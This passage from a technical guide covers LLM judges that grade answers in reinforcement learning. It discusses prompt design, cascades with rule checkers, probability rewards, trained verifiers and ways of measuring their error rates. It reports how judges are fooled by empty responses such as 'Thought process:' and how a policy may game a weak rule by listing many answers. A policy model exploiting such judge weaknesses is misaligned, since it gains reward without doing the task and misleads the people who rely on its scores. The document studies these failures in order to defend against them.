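Asking the question more precisely can prevent many disputes about equivalence. The first three references in the table come from Ma and colleagues, and the last two come from the instructions Zhu and Kang gave their GPT-5 judge. The response in the third row is invented.

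| The question asks for | Reference | Response in another form | More precise question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The work done on a box | 4.9 J | 4.9 N·m | Ask for the number of joules |
| Two partial pressures | 30.0 torr, 26.3 torr | a sentence giving 30.0 and 26.32 torr | Name the gases in order and state the precision |
| The equation of a line | x = 4 + 8t, y = 1 + 2t, z = 17 − t | x = 4 + 16t, y = 1 + 4t, z = 17 − 2t | Ask for x where the line meets the plane z = 0 |
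| A value of k | 12 or −12 | 12 | State whether one value is enough |
| Whether a certain fraction exists | 28/52 | "Yes" | Ask for the fraction |

The two equations in the third row describe the same line, but a rule that compares them term by term will reject the second. At z = 0 both give x = 140, an integer that any checker can compare. In the second row, the reference doesn't name the gases, so a response that swaps the two pressures could pass. In the last row, "Yes" is correct, but accepting it gives a model that skips the calculation an even chance of guessing right.

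When a question has several parts, the judge still gives a single YES or NO. If it accepts a response with only one part right, the policy gains little by solving the others. If it requires every part, a policy that gets each of three parts right 70% of the time, independently, earns the reward only 34% of the time. Albalak and colleagues removed nearly 88,000 questions that their filters flagged as having several parts, because they considered partial credit an unsolved problem. A developer can keep some of these questions by splitting them, if each part makes sense on its own and has its own reference answer.

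## Designing the judge's input and verdict

Once the questions and references are ready, the developer has to write the judge's prompt and decide how to turn the judge's output into a reward. Small changes can have large effects. In one test by Zhao and colleagues, deleting the question from the prompt cut a judge's false-positive rate on empty responses from 87.6% to zero.

### The whole response or only the answer

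A response to the subset question might contain 600 tokens of working and end with 524287 in a box. The judge can read all of it, only the last line, or only the number in the box.

Zhao and colleagues' standard prompt gives the judge the whole response but tells it to compare only the final answer with the reference, and to output NO if the solution is unclear, incomplete or ambiguous. Many judges still accepted a response that said only "Thought process:", so a developer can't rely on an instruction to make a judge reject responses with no answer.

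Su and colleagues gave their judge only the last non-empty line of each response. This hides most of the working, which could otherwise influence the verdict, and the policy doesn't have to follow any format. However, the last line may not contain the answer. If a correct solution ends with "This completes the count", the judge receives only that remark. A one-line response such as "Thought process:" still reaches the judge in full.

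*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives its judge only the policy's boxed answer. The policy could still write "Thought process:" inside the box, but it would have much less room to influence the judge.

Extraction also introduces errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the extraction method alone can shift scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) describe a question whose answer is four pairs of numbers. One response put each pair in its own box, and the strictest of their rule-based checkers rejected it. An extractor that keeps only the last box would give the judge one of the four pairs, and the judge would have to return NO.

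For short answers, the contents of the box are probably still the best input, as long as the extractor can handle several boxes. The judge can't check the working, but it doesn't need the working to compare final answers.

### With or without the question

The judge sometimes needs the question to recognize a correct answer. One of Xu and colleagues' examples asks which clock shows the correct time more often, one that is a minute slow or one that has stopped. The reference is a full sentence about the stopped clock, and the model answered only "stopped". Without the question, a judge can't tell whether this word answers it. Huang and colleagues added the question to their trained judges' prompts to provide this kind of context.

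But including the question also makes some judges much easier to fool. Zhao and colleagues tested two Qwen2.5 judges with and without the question, using ten responses that contain no answer, such as "Solution" and a single colon. The table gives the average false-positive rates.

| Dataset | 72B judge, with question | 72B judge, without | 7B judge, with question | 7B judge, without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
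| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 87.6% | 0.0% | 12.8% | 0.7% |
| MATH | 78.7% | 2.8% | 22.1% | 6.1% |
| AIME (harder competitions) | 54.0% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 51.4% | 4.9% | 9.0% | 0.2% |
| NaturalReasoning (open questions) | 62.3% | 50.1% | 15.2% | 2.3% |

False positives nearly disappeared on the mathematics sets, although the smaller judge still accepted "Solution" for 22.2% of MATH questions. On NaturalReasoning, the larger judge still accepted half of the empty responses.

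As a possible explanation, Zhao and colleagues note that Claude 4 sometimes solved the question itself and compared the reference with its own solution. On the subset question, a judge that does this gets 524288, finds the same number in the reference and writes YES, whatever the policy wrote. A judge that isn't shown the question can't solve it. This hypothesis fits the large drop on mathematics.

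All ten test responses deserved a NO, so the experiment can't measure how many correct answers a judge would reject without the question. Zhao and colleagues recommend leaving the question out for mathematics, but they warn that general questions often require it. A developer could also decide case by case whether to include the question. The judge needs it to interpret a reference such as "stopped", but not one such as 524288. Leaving the question out is also safer when it specifies the unit and form of the answer.

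### Reasoning before the verdict

*Seed1.5-Thinking* compares two judges that ByteDance built. Seed-Verifier reads the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer. It follows principles written by people and, without reasoning first, returns YES if the two answers are mathematically equivalent. Seed-Thinking-Verifier reasons through the similarities and differences between the two answers before it gives a verdict.

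ByteDance treated judging as a mathematical reasoning task and trained the second judge on it alongside other such tasks. A verdict on a pair of answers is either right or wrong, so training can reward it in the same way as the solution to a mathematics problem.

On the training examples, Seed-Verifier was right more than 98% of the time and Seed-Thinking-Verifier more than 99%. On a test set of 456 cases labeled by people, the figures were 82.7% and 99.3%, or about 79 errors against 3. But ByteDance had picked these cases because Seed-Verifier couldn't handle them stably. That would favor Seed-Thinking-Verifier even if the two judges were equally good overall, since the test selects for Seed-Verifier's weak points. Seed-Thinking-Verifier can resolve most of the cases that trouble Seed-Verifier, but Seed-Verifier's 17% error rate on this test shouldn't be taken as its error rate on ordinary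 answers.

ByteDance also says that the second judge makes reward hacking more difficult. Its explanation is that a policy may find loopholes in a judge that doesn't think, and that detailed reasoning makes them harder to exploit. It reports no hacking test, and cases such as 2^19 and 524288 are hard comparisons, not attempts to fool the judge. (Huang and colleagues found that judges that reason were easier to fool than judges that rule directly.)

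Reasoning also uses a lot of GPU time, according to ByteDance, which gives no figures. Xu and colleagues measured the difference with two versions of their small judge, one that wrote an analysis before its verdict and one that gave its verdict directly. Training a policy took 53.73 hours with the first and 18.71 hours with the second. The resulting policies performed about equally well, so they used the direct version. Their judge compared short boxed answers, however, and reasoning may still be worth the extra time on the difficult comparisons that ByteDance collected.

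A developer can also get a judge to reason without training, by asking for it in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues tried this on the same ten empty responses. They asked four judges to reason step by step, sampled five verdicts for each response and took the majority. Each cell of the next table gives the average false-positive rate for a single direct verdict, followed by the rate with reasoning and voting.

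| Dataset | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3-70B | Llama3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 87.6 → 95.5% | 12.8 → 87.6% | 83.4 → 96.7% | 79.1 → 77.9% |
| MATH | 78.7 → 81.0% | 22.1 → 51.6% | 87.7 → 82.8% | 85.6 → 42.5% |
| AIME | 54.0 → 38.1% | 3.9 → 4.2% | 89.1 → 57.4% | 82.0 → 7.9% |
| Exam questions | 51.4 → 5.3% | 9.0 → 34.6% | 66.2 → 43.4% | 55.0 → 30.8% |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3 → 34.5% | 15.2 → 23.9% | 76.6 → 66.8% | 83.0 → 48.4% |

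The change helped in most cases, but it made the 7B Qwen judge, which had been the most robust of the four, worse on every dataset. Even where the rates fell, most remained far too high for a training reward. Zhao and colleagues introduced reasoning and voting together, so the results don't separate their effects.

With reasoning, all four judges accepted empty responses most often on GSM8K, the easiest mathematics set, and least often on AIME, the hardest. We would expect this if the judges used the extra space to solve the problem and then compared the reference with their own answer. Telling the judge not to solve the question might help, but General-Verifier, a specialized judge whose prompt includes that instruction, still accepted "Thought process:" for 87.0% of AIME questions.

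Taking a majority vote over several verdicts makes a judge's occasional errors rarer but its frequent errors more common. If a judge accepts an empty response 10% of the time, a majority of five independent verdicts accepts it only about 0.9% of the time. If the judge accepts it 90% of the time, the majority accepts it about 99% of the time. Voting this way also takes five times as many judge calls.

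Taking a majority vote over several verdicts may not help much with ordinary responses either. Su and colleagues found that the number of votes had little effect on how well Qwen2.5-72B's majority verdicts agreed with GPT-4o, so they used a single verdict.

### A verdict or a probability

Before the judge writes YES or NO, it computes a probability for each word. Su and colleagues used these probabilities as a reward:

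- P(YES), if the verdict is YES
- 1 − P(NO), if the verdict is NO
- 0, if the judge writes something else

If the words YES and NO have nearly all the probability between them, the first two lines give the same number, and the reward is the judge's probability that the answer is correct.

Suppose a judge that is unsure about 2^19 gives YES a probability of 0.7. If it samples its verdict, the binary reward is 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise. The probability reward is always 0.7, which gives the policy the same average reward with less noise. If the judge instead always outputs the more likely verdict, the binary reward is always 1 and doesn't reflect the judge's uncertainty.

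Su and colleagues compared the two rewards under three training algorithms related to GRPO. The judge was either Qwen2.5-72B or a 7B model trained on its verdicts. The table gives the accuracy of the trained policies.

| Algorithm and judge | Mathematics, binary | Mathematics, probability | Many subjects, binary | Many subjects, probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REINFORCE, 72B | 62.7% | 62.3% | 26.6% | 30.3% |
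| REINFORCE, 7B | 62.5% | 62.2% | 27.3% | 31.2% |
| REINFORCE++, 72B | 61.6% | 61.2% | 30.3% | 28.8% |
| REINFORCE++, 7B | 62.0% | 61.3% | 29.1% | 29.0% |
| RLOO, 72B | 61.6% | 62.4% | 28.4% | 30.6% |
| RLOO, 7B | 63.0% | 62.9% | 28.1% | 30.0% |

In mathematics, the two rewards perform about equally well. Su and colleagues think this is because the judge's probabilities for most of these verdicts are close to 0 or 1. On the questions from many subjects, the probability reward scored 1.9 to 3.9 points higher than the other reward with two of the algorithms and up to 1.5 points lower with the third. This is some evidence for using the probability reward when the references are long or loosely worded.

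Qwen2.5-72B graded the final test, but it had also either supplied the training rewards or been used to train the judge that supplied them. A policy that had learned what Qwen2.5-72B tends to accept would score well on the test even if its answers were wrong, and it might learn this faster from a finely graded reward.

A probability reward can also train the model on small differences between wrong answers, which a binary reward would usually ignore. Suppose all eight responses to a question are wrong, and the judge gives seven of them a 1% probability of being correct and the eighth 3%. Binary rewards would probably all be 0, so there would be no update. With probability rewards, the GRPO formula gives the eighth response an advantage of +2.47, the same as if the judge had accepted it and rejected the others. Su and colleagues avoided this by normalizing over a whole batch, where other questions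 have rewards close to 1, so a gap of 0.02 stays small. A developer who combines GRPO with probability rewards should do something similar or round low probabilities down to 0.

Using the probability of a judge's verdict as the reward works poorly when the judge reasons first. Once the judge has written an argument for one verdict, it will probably give that verdict a probability close to 1, even if a second attempt would have argued for the other.

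### Sending only the rejections to the judge

In a cascade, the judge reads only what the rule rejects, so its benefit depends on how many of the rejected answers are correct. To measure this, Xu and colleagues had a 7B reasoning model write four responses to each of the more than 250,000 problems in Big-Math. A rule-based checker called Prime Verifier rejected 226,000 responses that had a boxed answer. Two language models then reviewed these rejections, and a response counted as correct only if both accepted it.

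By this standard, 87,000 of the rejected responses, or 38.5%, were correct. The team checked 200 of them by hand and found one mistake. That check covered only responses that both models had accepted, so it couldn't show how many correct responses the models missed. The 38.5% also isn't the rule's false-negative rate, because it leaves out the correct responses that the rule accepted.

The same problem appeared during training. In the early stages, Prime Verifier marked every response wrong for about 50% of the questions, while the two language models did so for only 35%. For the roughly 15% of questions that made up the difference, the policy had produced a correct response at least once but learned nothing from it, because all its rewards were 0.

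Xu and colleagues built TinyV, a judge with 1.5 billion parameters, to recover such answers. It reads the question, the reference and the boxed answer. Adding it to Prime Verifier increased the time per training step by only 6%. Average accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 51.8% to 54.5% for a policy trained from Qwen2.5-7B, and from 57.2% to 60.0% for one trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

Most of this gain comes from one benchmark, HardVerify-Math, which the team assembled from questions that had caused false negatives. The first policy gained 10.0 points on it and the second 6.4. On the other three benchmarks, the first policy gained an average of 0.2 points and the second 1.6. These averages may be too low, because Prime Verifier graded those benchmarks and would have rejected some correct answers there too.

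Huang and colleagues found a similar benefit with a different rule and an untrained judge of the same size. Their cascade raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 55.0% to 57.3%, but it added 25.7% to the training time. Their judge wrote out its reasoning, which probably explains much of the extra time. They also found that a judge used alone may recognize fewer correct answers than the cascade, because small models can overthink simple comparisons. In a cascade, the rule has already accepted most of the correct answers that need only a simple comparison.

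### What the cascade leaves open

The judge in a cascade can only turn a NO into a YES. If its error rates are measured on the responses that the rule rejected, the combined rates are

false-negative rate = m_rule × m_judge

false-positive rate = f_rule + (1 − f_rule) × f_judge

where m is a scorer's own false-negative rate and f its own false-positive rate. The first line can never exceed m_rule, so even a poor judge does no harm there. The second line can never fall below f_rule, and it has no useful upper limit. If the judge accepts everything, the false-positive rate is 100%.

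Suppose the policy gets 500 of 1,000 responses right. The rule accepts 86% of the correct responses and none of the wrong ones, so it rejects 70 correct and 500 wrong responses. The judge then accepts half of those 70 and 2% of those 500. The cascade cuts false negatives from 70 to 35 but adds 10 false positives, which looks like a good trade.

Now suppose that 200 of the wrong responses consist only of "Thought process:" and that the judge accepts 90% of those, about the rate Zhao and colleagues measured for the 72B Qwen judge on GSM8K. The rule correctly rejects all 200 and passes them on to the judge, which accepts 180 of them and 6 of the other 300. False positives rise from 10 to 186, while false negatives stay at 35. The cascade is therefore no safer against this kind of response than the judge alone.

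A cascade that accepts whatever either of two checkers accepts can gain correct responses, but it can also gain wrong ones, even when the responses are ordinary. Tao and colleagues tested several checkers on 750 responses to the HardVerify-Math questions, and their percentages imply that 386 were correct and 364 wrong. The Math-Verify library accepted 149 correct responses and 6 wrong ones, while the small judge that Ma and colleagues trained for *General-Reasoner* accepted 191 correct and 23 wrong. A cascade of the two would therefore accept at least 191 correct responses and at least 23 wrong ones, which is nearly four times as many wrong responses as Math-Verify accepted alone.

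Another version of the Math-Verify checker, from the training library verl, accepted 264 correct responses and no wrong ones, which is a bigger improvement than this judge could provide. It makes sense to improve the rule before adding a judge, because the judge then has fewer correct answers to recover.

The rejected responses also include answers that are nearly right. In an example from *Hybrid Reinforcement*, OpenAI's o3 accepted a set of solutions that was only partially correct. A rule would have rejected it, but in a cascade the judge makes the final decision on these cases. TinyV's prompt may add to the risk, since it describes the task as finding correct answers that were wrongly marked incorrect. Gupta and Joshi point out that Xu and colleagues didn't report how often TinyV accepts wrong answers.

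HERO, a method proposed by Tao and colleagues, combines the rule with a second scorer, a reward model that sees no reference. It rescales the reward model's scores separately for responses the rule rejects and those it accepts. Rejected responses get rewards between −α and α, and accepted ones get rewards between 1 − β and 1 + β. If α and β are small, a rejected response can never get a higher reward than an accepted one, however high its reward model score. On mathematics questions with answers that are hard to verify, a 4B policy trained this way scored 66.3%, against 57.1% with the rule alone and 54.6% with the reward model alone. A language model graded these answers.

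The limit holds only if the rule accepts at least one response in the group. When it rejects all eight, the reward model alone determines which responses get a positive advantage. If the trainer then divides by the standard deviation, as the original GRPO formula does, α cancels out, so a small α no longer keeps the updates small. Wrong responses to the hardest questions can then get a full-sized advantage for length or style, just as they would without a rule.

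## Training the judge

A large general model can judge answers with only a prompt, but reinforcement learning calls the judge for every response, so a small judge saves a lot of computation. Small general models are worse judges, however. When Su and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as the judge without further training, the policy scored 58.8% on their mathematics test, compared with 62.7% when they used the 72-billion-parameter model from the same family. Training the small model to judge raised the policy's score to 62.5%.

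### Predicting the label

Each training example holds a question, a reference, a response, and a label that marks the response as correct or not. For the subset question, one example might pair the reference 524288 with a response ending in 2^19 and the label YES, and another might pair it with 524287 and the label NO. The developer puts everything except the label into the judge's prompt and trains the judge to predict the label as its next word. The usual loss, the number that training tries to make small, is the cross-entropy:

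loss = −log p(label | question, reference, response)

If the judge gives YES a probability of 0.7 for 2^19, the loss is −log 0.7 ≈ 0.36. If it gives YES a probability of 0.99 for 524287, the correct label, NO, has a probability of 0.01, and the loss is about 4.6. Each training step changes the log-odds of YES in proportion to y − p(YES), where y is 1 for the label YES and 0 for NO. This difference is +0.3 in the first case and −0.99 in the second, so confident mistakes get the largest corrections.

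*Generative Verifiers* (2024) describes models trained this way, with the probability of "Yes" as the score. Those models had no reference answer, but the loss is the same. A second version wrote out its reasoning before the verdict. Training such a judge requires examples of reasoning as well as labels, and the loss includes a term for every token of reasoning. With 200 tokens of reasoning, the verdict is only one of 201 terms, so the loss mostly trains the judge to imitate the reasoning.

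### Collecting responses

Su and colleagues trained their judge on responses from a policy during reinforcement learning, so the training data resembled the text it would later grade, including the untidy formatting a policy produces early in training. Ma and colleagues used solutions that Gemini 2.0 Flash had written during question filtering.

Two other teams wanted judges that would work on any model's output. For *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected 191,600 responses from 19 models, using 24 datasets and eight kinds of prompt. They trained the judge on responses from 15 of the models and 17 of the datasets, and kept the rest to test it on unfamiliar material. For *CompassVerifier*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) began with more than 1.3 million responses from 53 models.

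Real responses contain few examples of any one unusual notation, so both teams generated more. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o write three to five equivalent forms of an answer, such as "two thousand seven hundred" for 2700. They also worded the sentence that states the final answer in more than 1,000 different ways. Liu and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite formulas and checked the results with a symbolic algebra program.

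### Labeling them

To decide which responses were correct, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o label each one twice, with different prompts. People resolved the disagreements and also checked the harder mathematics problems. The written guidelines cover cases that a plain comparison leaves open. A response is incorrect if it never settles on an answer, or if it is irrelevant but happens to contain the right one.

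Liu and colleagues relied more on models. Three Qwen2.5 models first judged each response, and the team discarded those on which all three agreed because they were too easy to be useful. DeepSeek-V3 then judged the rest under several prompts. If its verdicts on a response agreed, the team added the response to the training set with that label. People labeled the responses still in dispute, mainly for a test set called VerifierBench. Most of these responses turned out to be wrong, which Liu and colleagues took as a sign that language models may tend to accept too many answers.

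The labels also determine what the judge treats as correct. If a question asks for a fraction in lowest terms and the response gives 21/45 instead of 7/15, the guidelines of Chen and colleagues require only mathematical equivalence, while those of Liu and colleagues count an unsimplified answer as incorrect. Judges trained on the two sets of labels could give opposite verdicts on the same response.

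### Balancing YES and NO

The mix of YES and NO labels in the training set affects how strict the judge is. Suppose a feature is three times as common in correct responses as in wrong ones. If half the labels are YES, the odds that a response with this feature is correct are 3 to 1, and a well-trained judge gives YES a probability of 75%. If only 20% of the labels are YES, the odds are 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 to 1, the probability drops to 43%, and the verdict becomes NO. Adding wrong responses therefore makes the judge stricter on doubtful cases. Because the policy's accuracy changes during its training, no fixed mix stays right for the whole run.

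Su and colleagues kept whatever mix of YES and NO labels their policy produced. Their untrained policy was right on 43.4% of the mathematics test and 15.0% of the multi-subject test, and a policy trained in a similar way reached 61.6% and 28.4%. With equal numbers of questions from each source, probably between 29% and 45% of the labels were YES. Ma and colleagues dropped questions that Gemini answered correctly in all eight attempts or in none. Every remaining question has both correct and wrong solutions, which makes it harder for the judge to guess the label from the question alone.

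Besides equal numbers of right and wrong responses, the training data needs some wrong responses that are hard to spot. In one VerifierBench case, the task is to put 17 words in alphabetical order, and the response's only mistake is swapping "ocean" and "octennial". The judge has to compare the answers in detail to catch mistakes like this.

### A large teacher and a small student

Su and colleagues wanted a judge for subjects in which rule-based checking fails. They had 773,000 mathematics questions from Chinese elementary, middle and high schools, and 638,000 college-level exam questions in at least 48 subjects. Medicine, law, economics, management and civil engineering were among the most common. They used GPT-4o-mini to translate everything into English and removed the options from the exam questions, which had been multiple choice. The mathematics reference answers were long, averaging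 34 to 54 words depending on the school level, and often included working along with the answer.

The team sampled 20,000 questions from each source and trained a Qwen2.5-7B policy on them. The policy generated four responses per question, and Qwen2.5-72B, the teacher, judged each response to provide the reward. Saving every response with its verdict gave 40,000 × 4 = 160,000 labeled examples and required no work beyond the training run. The team then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the student, on these verdicts, and excluded the 40,000 questions from later policy training.

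As a check on the teacher, Su and colleagues compared its verdicts with GPT-4o's, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.864 for mathematics and 0.881 for the other subjects. If both models output YES half of the time, chance agreement is 50%, and a kappa of 0.864 means they agree on about 93% of responses. At that rate, GPT-4o would disagree with several thousand of the 160,000 labels, and the two models may share errors that this comparison can't detect.

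The next table gives the accuracy of policies trained with the student's yes-or-no verdicts or with a rule, on growing numbers of questions.

| Training questions | Mathematics, rule | Mathematics, student | Many subjects, rule | Many subjects, student |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20,000 | 58.2% | 63.4% | 26.2% | 30.8% |
| 40,000 | 62.1% | 64.1% | 24.0% | 32.4% |
| 60,000 | 63.1% | 63.6% | 20.1% | 33.3% |
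| 80,000 | 61.4% | 64.8% | 18.0% | 34.6% |
| 100,000 | 51.7% | 65.0% | 16.9% | 35.0% |

The policy kept improving with more data when the student was the judge, but eventually got worse when the rule was. The rule was weak, since it accepted any response that contained the reference answer. A policy could satisfy it by listing many possible answers, so the decline may well be reward hacking, although Su and colleagues didn't establish the cause. A stricter rule might have worked better.

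The student also did well on two datasets it had not been trained on. Policies trained with it scored 39.8% on NaturalReasoning and 44.0% on WebInstruct, compared with 29.4% and 33.9% for policies trained with the rule. But the teacher again graded all these tests, so its errors could have inflated the scores.

Liu and colleagues tested Su and colleagues' judge more independently, by using it to train Qwen3-4B-Base and grading the results with the rule-based Math-Verify library. The policy scored 80.5% on MATH-500, compared with 63.1% for one trained with Math-Verify as the reward. Most developers should expect a smaller gap, because the team had removed all questions with integer answers from the training set, and those are the easiest for a rule to grade.

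### Four trained judges

| Judge | Base model | Training data | Labels from | Output | Reported accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge of Su and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 160,000 responses from a policy in training | Qwen2.5-72B | YES or NO | 78.5% on VerifierBench, measured by Liu and colleagues |
| General-Verifier, from Ma and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Gemini 2.0 Flash's solutions to web questions | Gemini 2.0 Flash | reasoning, then true or false | accepts 78.7% of answers that Gemini accepts |
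| xVerify, from Chen and colleagues | 14 models from five families, 0.5B to 32B | 43,204 responses, some of them rewritten | GPT-4o twice, and people | correct or incorrect, no reasoning | 96.9% to 97.5% on its own test set, 95.5% to 96.7% on unfamiliar datasets |
| CompassVerifier, from Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 3B to 32B | 96,832 examples, 44% of them from augmentation | mainly DeepSeek-V3 | correct, incorrect or invalid | 85.0% to 90.8% on VerifierBench |

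The accuracies in the last column come from different tests, so they can't be ranked directly. On VerifierBench, the 8B version of xVerify scored 80.8%, far below its score on its own test set, and the 7B CompassVerifier scored 87.5%. CompassVerifier has an advantage on VerifierBench because its training data came from the same collection process as the benchmark. It also led on the hard part of a test set built by another group, with 88.1% against 83.2% for xVerify and 82.4% for Su and colleagues' judge.

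Training on CompassVerifier's basic examples raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on VerifierBench from 57.9%, with only a prompt, to 84.0%. Adding the rewritten formulas and the examples modeled on known mistakes raised it another 3.5 points. Some of the first gain reflects the choice of test cases, because Liu and colleagues had removed all those on which the Qwen2.5 models agreed.

Chen and colleagues had xVerify give only a verdict, without reasoning first, and their tests of GPT-4o support the choice. Asking GPT-4o to reason first raised its accuracy on their test set from 96.4% to 97.0%, but lowered it slightly on the unfamiliar datasets and raised the cost of grading the test set from $13.09 to $20.15. The smallest xVerify model, with half a billion parameters, scored 96.9% on the test set. Size mattered more for unfamiliar mathematics, where that model scored 91.9% and a version with 14 billion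 parameters scored 95.7%.

A judge's accuracy on hard cases is a poor predictor of how well the policy it trains will perform. In the experiment with Qwen3-4B-Base, an untrained Qwen2.5-32B judge had an accuracy of 63.8% on VerifierBench and the 32B CompassVerifier had 90.8%, but the policies trained with them scored 81.6% and 83.3% on MATH-500. Presumably, most responses in training are easier to judge than those in VerifierBench, so both judges got most of the rewards right.

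Ma and colleagues found a similarly modest benefit with General-Verifier. After 120 training steps, a 4B policy trained with it scored 60.1% on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects, compared with 58.1% for one trained with Math-Verify. On mathematics, the difference was only 0.4 points.

### Rewarding correct verdicts

A developer can also train the judge by reinforcement learning, as ByteDance did with Seed-Thinking-Verifier. For each labeled example, the judge writes its reasoning and a verdict several times, and gets a reward of 1 each time the verdict matches the label.

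If the judge compares 2^19 with 524288 eight times and outputs YES five times, the GRPO formula gives each YES an advantage of about +0.72 and each NO about −1.21. Training then makes the reasoning that led to YES more likely, and no teacher has to write reasoning for the judge to imitate.

With this method, the judge can earn the reward by guessing or through bad reasoning, as with any yes-or-no question. The method also can't correct a mistake the judge always makes. If the judge accepts "Thought process:" in all eight attempts, all eight rewards are 0 and the method doesn't update the judge. Cross-entropy training would make its largest correction in this case, which is a good reason to use it first.

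*Calibrated Reasoning* (2025) describes a judge whose reward also depends on its confidence. The judge rates two responses from 0 to 10, and the reward comes from the cross-entropy between the rescaled ratings and the true labels. In the usual form, a rating of 9 contributes log 0.9 ≈ −0.11 if the response is correct and log 0.1 ≈ −2.30 if it is wrong, while a rating of 5 contributes −0.69 either way. When the judge is unsure, a middling rating therefore gives the highest expected reward. The judge is given no reference solution, so its task is closer to solving the problem than to comparing a response with a known answer.

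Learning to judge may also help a model solve problems. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that a model got better at producing solutions after being trained only to judge its own, with true labels from a checker.

### A 2026 judge without weight training

The strongest results from a 2026 judge come from *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026), which does not change the model's parameters. It starts with GPT-5.4-Mini and 5,000 labeled examples. It collects the judge's errors, groups those with a common cause, and drafts a rule for each group, with supporting examples and counterexamples. For instance, if the reference answer is 1 + π, then 1 + 3.14 is wrong in an exact calculation but may be acceptable in an applied problem.

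If a program can apply the rule, the system writes a code module that returns "correct", "incorrect" or "abstain". It keeps the module only if rerunning all 5,000 examples reveals no new errors. Rules that require judgment go into the prompt instead. When a new response arrives, the modules run first, and GPT-5.4-Mini decides only if all of them abstain. A module's rejection is final, unlike in the cascades described earlier, where the judge can overrule any rejection.

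| Judge | Average accuracy on four test sets |
| --- | --- |
| xVerify, 8B | 84.0% |
| CompassVerifier, 32B | 89.4% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, standard prompts | 91.0% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, AutoVerifier's prompt | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, AutoVerifier's prompt and code | 93.1% |

The modules also cut the number of calls to the model by 32%. However, AutoVerifier scores only slightly higher than the best of the trained judges, CoSineVerifier, a 4B model that can run calculations. On the three test sets with results for both, AutoVerifier averages 93.0% and CoSineVerifier 92.7%. GPT-5.4-Mini with standard prompts beats the 32B CompassVerifier, so the main reasons to train a judge may now be cost and control over the model rather than accuracy.

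Passing the 5,000 examples is limited evidence that any single module is accurate. If a module decides 100 of them without a mistake, its true error rate could still be about 3%.

### Mistakes that pass to the student

Like a majority vote, training a student on a teacher's verdicts removes the teacher's occasional errors and reinforces its frequent ones. If the teacher accepts a certain kind of response 90% of the time, the student's loss is lowest when it gives YES a probability of 0.9. A student that always outputs the more likely verdict then accepts every such response, whether that kind is correct or wrong.

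Su and colleagues' student model scored 78.5% on VerifierBench, while its teacher scored 66.6%. Averaging out random errors may partly explain the gap. The choice of test cases probably also lowered the teacher's score, because they were selected using disagreements among models from the teacher's own family.

Chen and colleagues asked their teacher, GPT-4o, for each verdict twice, with different prompts, which exposes verdicts that depend on the prompt. But if GPT-4o makes the same error with both prompts, that error goes into the training set unless a person happens to check it. Liu and colleagues' consensus labels have the same weakness, because DeepSeek-V3 can be wrong under every prompt.

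### Responses that attempt nothing

Even when every label is correct, a judge trained only on responses that contain an answer can still learn the wrong rule. It could learn to accept a response only if its answer matches the reference, or to reject a response only if its answer conflicts with the reference. Both rules fit the labels equally well, so the training loss doesn't favor either. But "Thought process:" contains no answer, so the first rule gives NO and the second gives YES.

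General-Verifier may have learned something like the second rule, which would help explain why it accepted "Thought process:" so often. Its training data consisted of short answers extracted from Gemini's solutions. In the training runs of Ma and colleagues, a separate program gave a reward of −0.5 to any response from which it could extract no answer, so the judge rarely received such responses. A developer who uses the judge without that program loses this protection.

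CompassVerifier's data includes some failures to answer, since its "invalid" label covers responses that break off, repeat themselves or refuse. Liu and colleagues warn that such responses are especially open to reward hacking. But most of them are long failed attempts, which look quite different from a two-word opening. The team's first filter could also have removed the most useful examples. If all three Qwen2.5 models wrongly accepted an empty response, the filter would have discarded it as an easy case because the models agreed.

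## Measuring the judge's accuracy before training

A judge's published accuracy is measured on other models' responses to other questions, so the developer should also measure its false-positive and false-negative rates on responses from the policy it will grade. These two rates largely determine how much the judge's errors slow training if the errors are random, but they are much less informative if the policy can learn to trigger the errors.

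### Building a test

The developer can sample one response to each of 1,000 training questions, using the same prompt and sampling settings as the training run. People then mark each response correct or wrong without seeing the judge's verdict. Suppose the policy solves 16.6% of the questions, and the judge accepts about 5% of wrong responses and rejects about 5% of correct ones.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
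| --- | --- | --- |
| 166 correct responses | 158 | 8 |
| 834 wrong responses | 42 | 792 |

The judge agrees with the people on 95% of the responses. That figure is misleading on its own, because a judge that rejected every response would agree with them on 83.4%, and a policy could learn nothing from such a judge. Reporting the two error rates separately would reveal this problem, because that judge's false-negative rate is 100%.

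Of the 200 accepted responses, 158 are correct, so about 79% of the rewards go to correct responses. If the policy later solves 76.1% of the questions and the error rates stay the same, the judge accepts about 723 correct responses and 12 wrong ones, so 98% of the rewards go to correct responses. Youden's J is 1 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.90 in both cases.

Both rates need a margin of error. The judge accepted 42 of 834 wrong responses, so the 95% interval for the false-positive rate runs from about 3.7% to 6.7%. The false-negative rate is estimated from only 166 correct responses, so its interval is wider, from about 2.5% to 9%. Halving the width of either interval requires about four times as many labeled responses.

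Some judge outputs contain no usable verdict. The developer should count these separately, as Xin did for rule-based checkers that crashed. Otherwise, a judge that returns no usable verdict on wrong responses would seem to reject them correctly.

The judge's error rates can change during training because the policy's responses change. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without references that rejected 68% of wrong solutions from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. A reference should reduce this effect but probably not eliminate it. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training. Before training, a developer can approximate the end-of-training responses with those of a stronger model or of a policy from an earlier run.

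### Who decides what is correct

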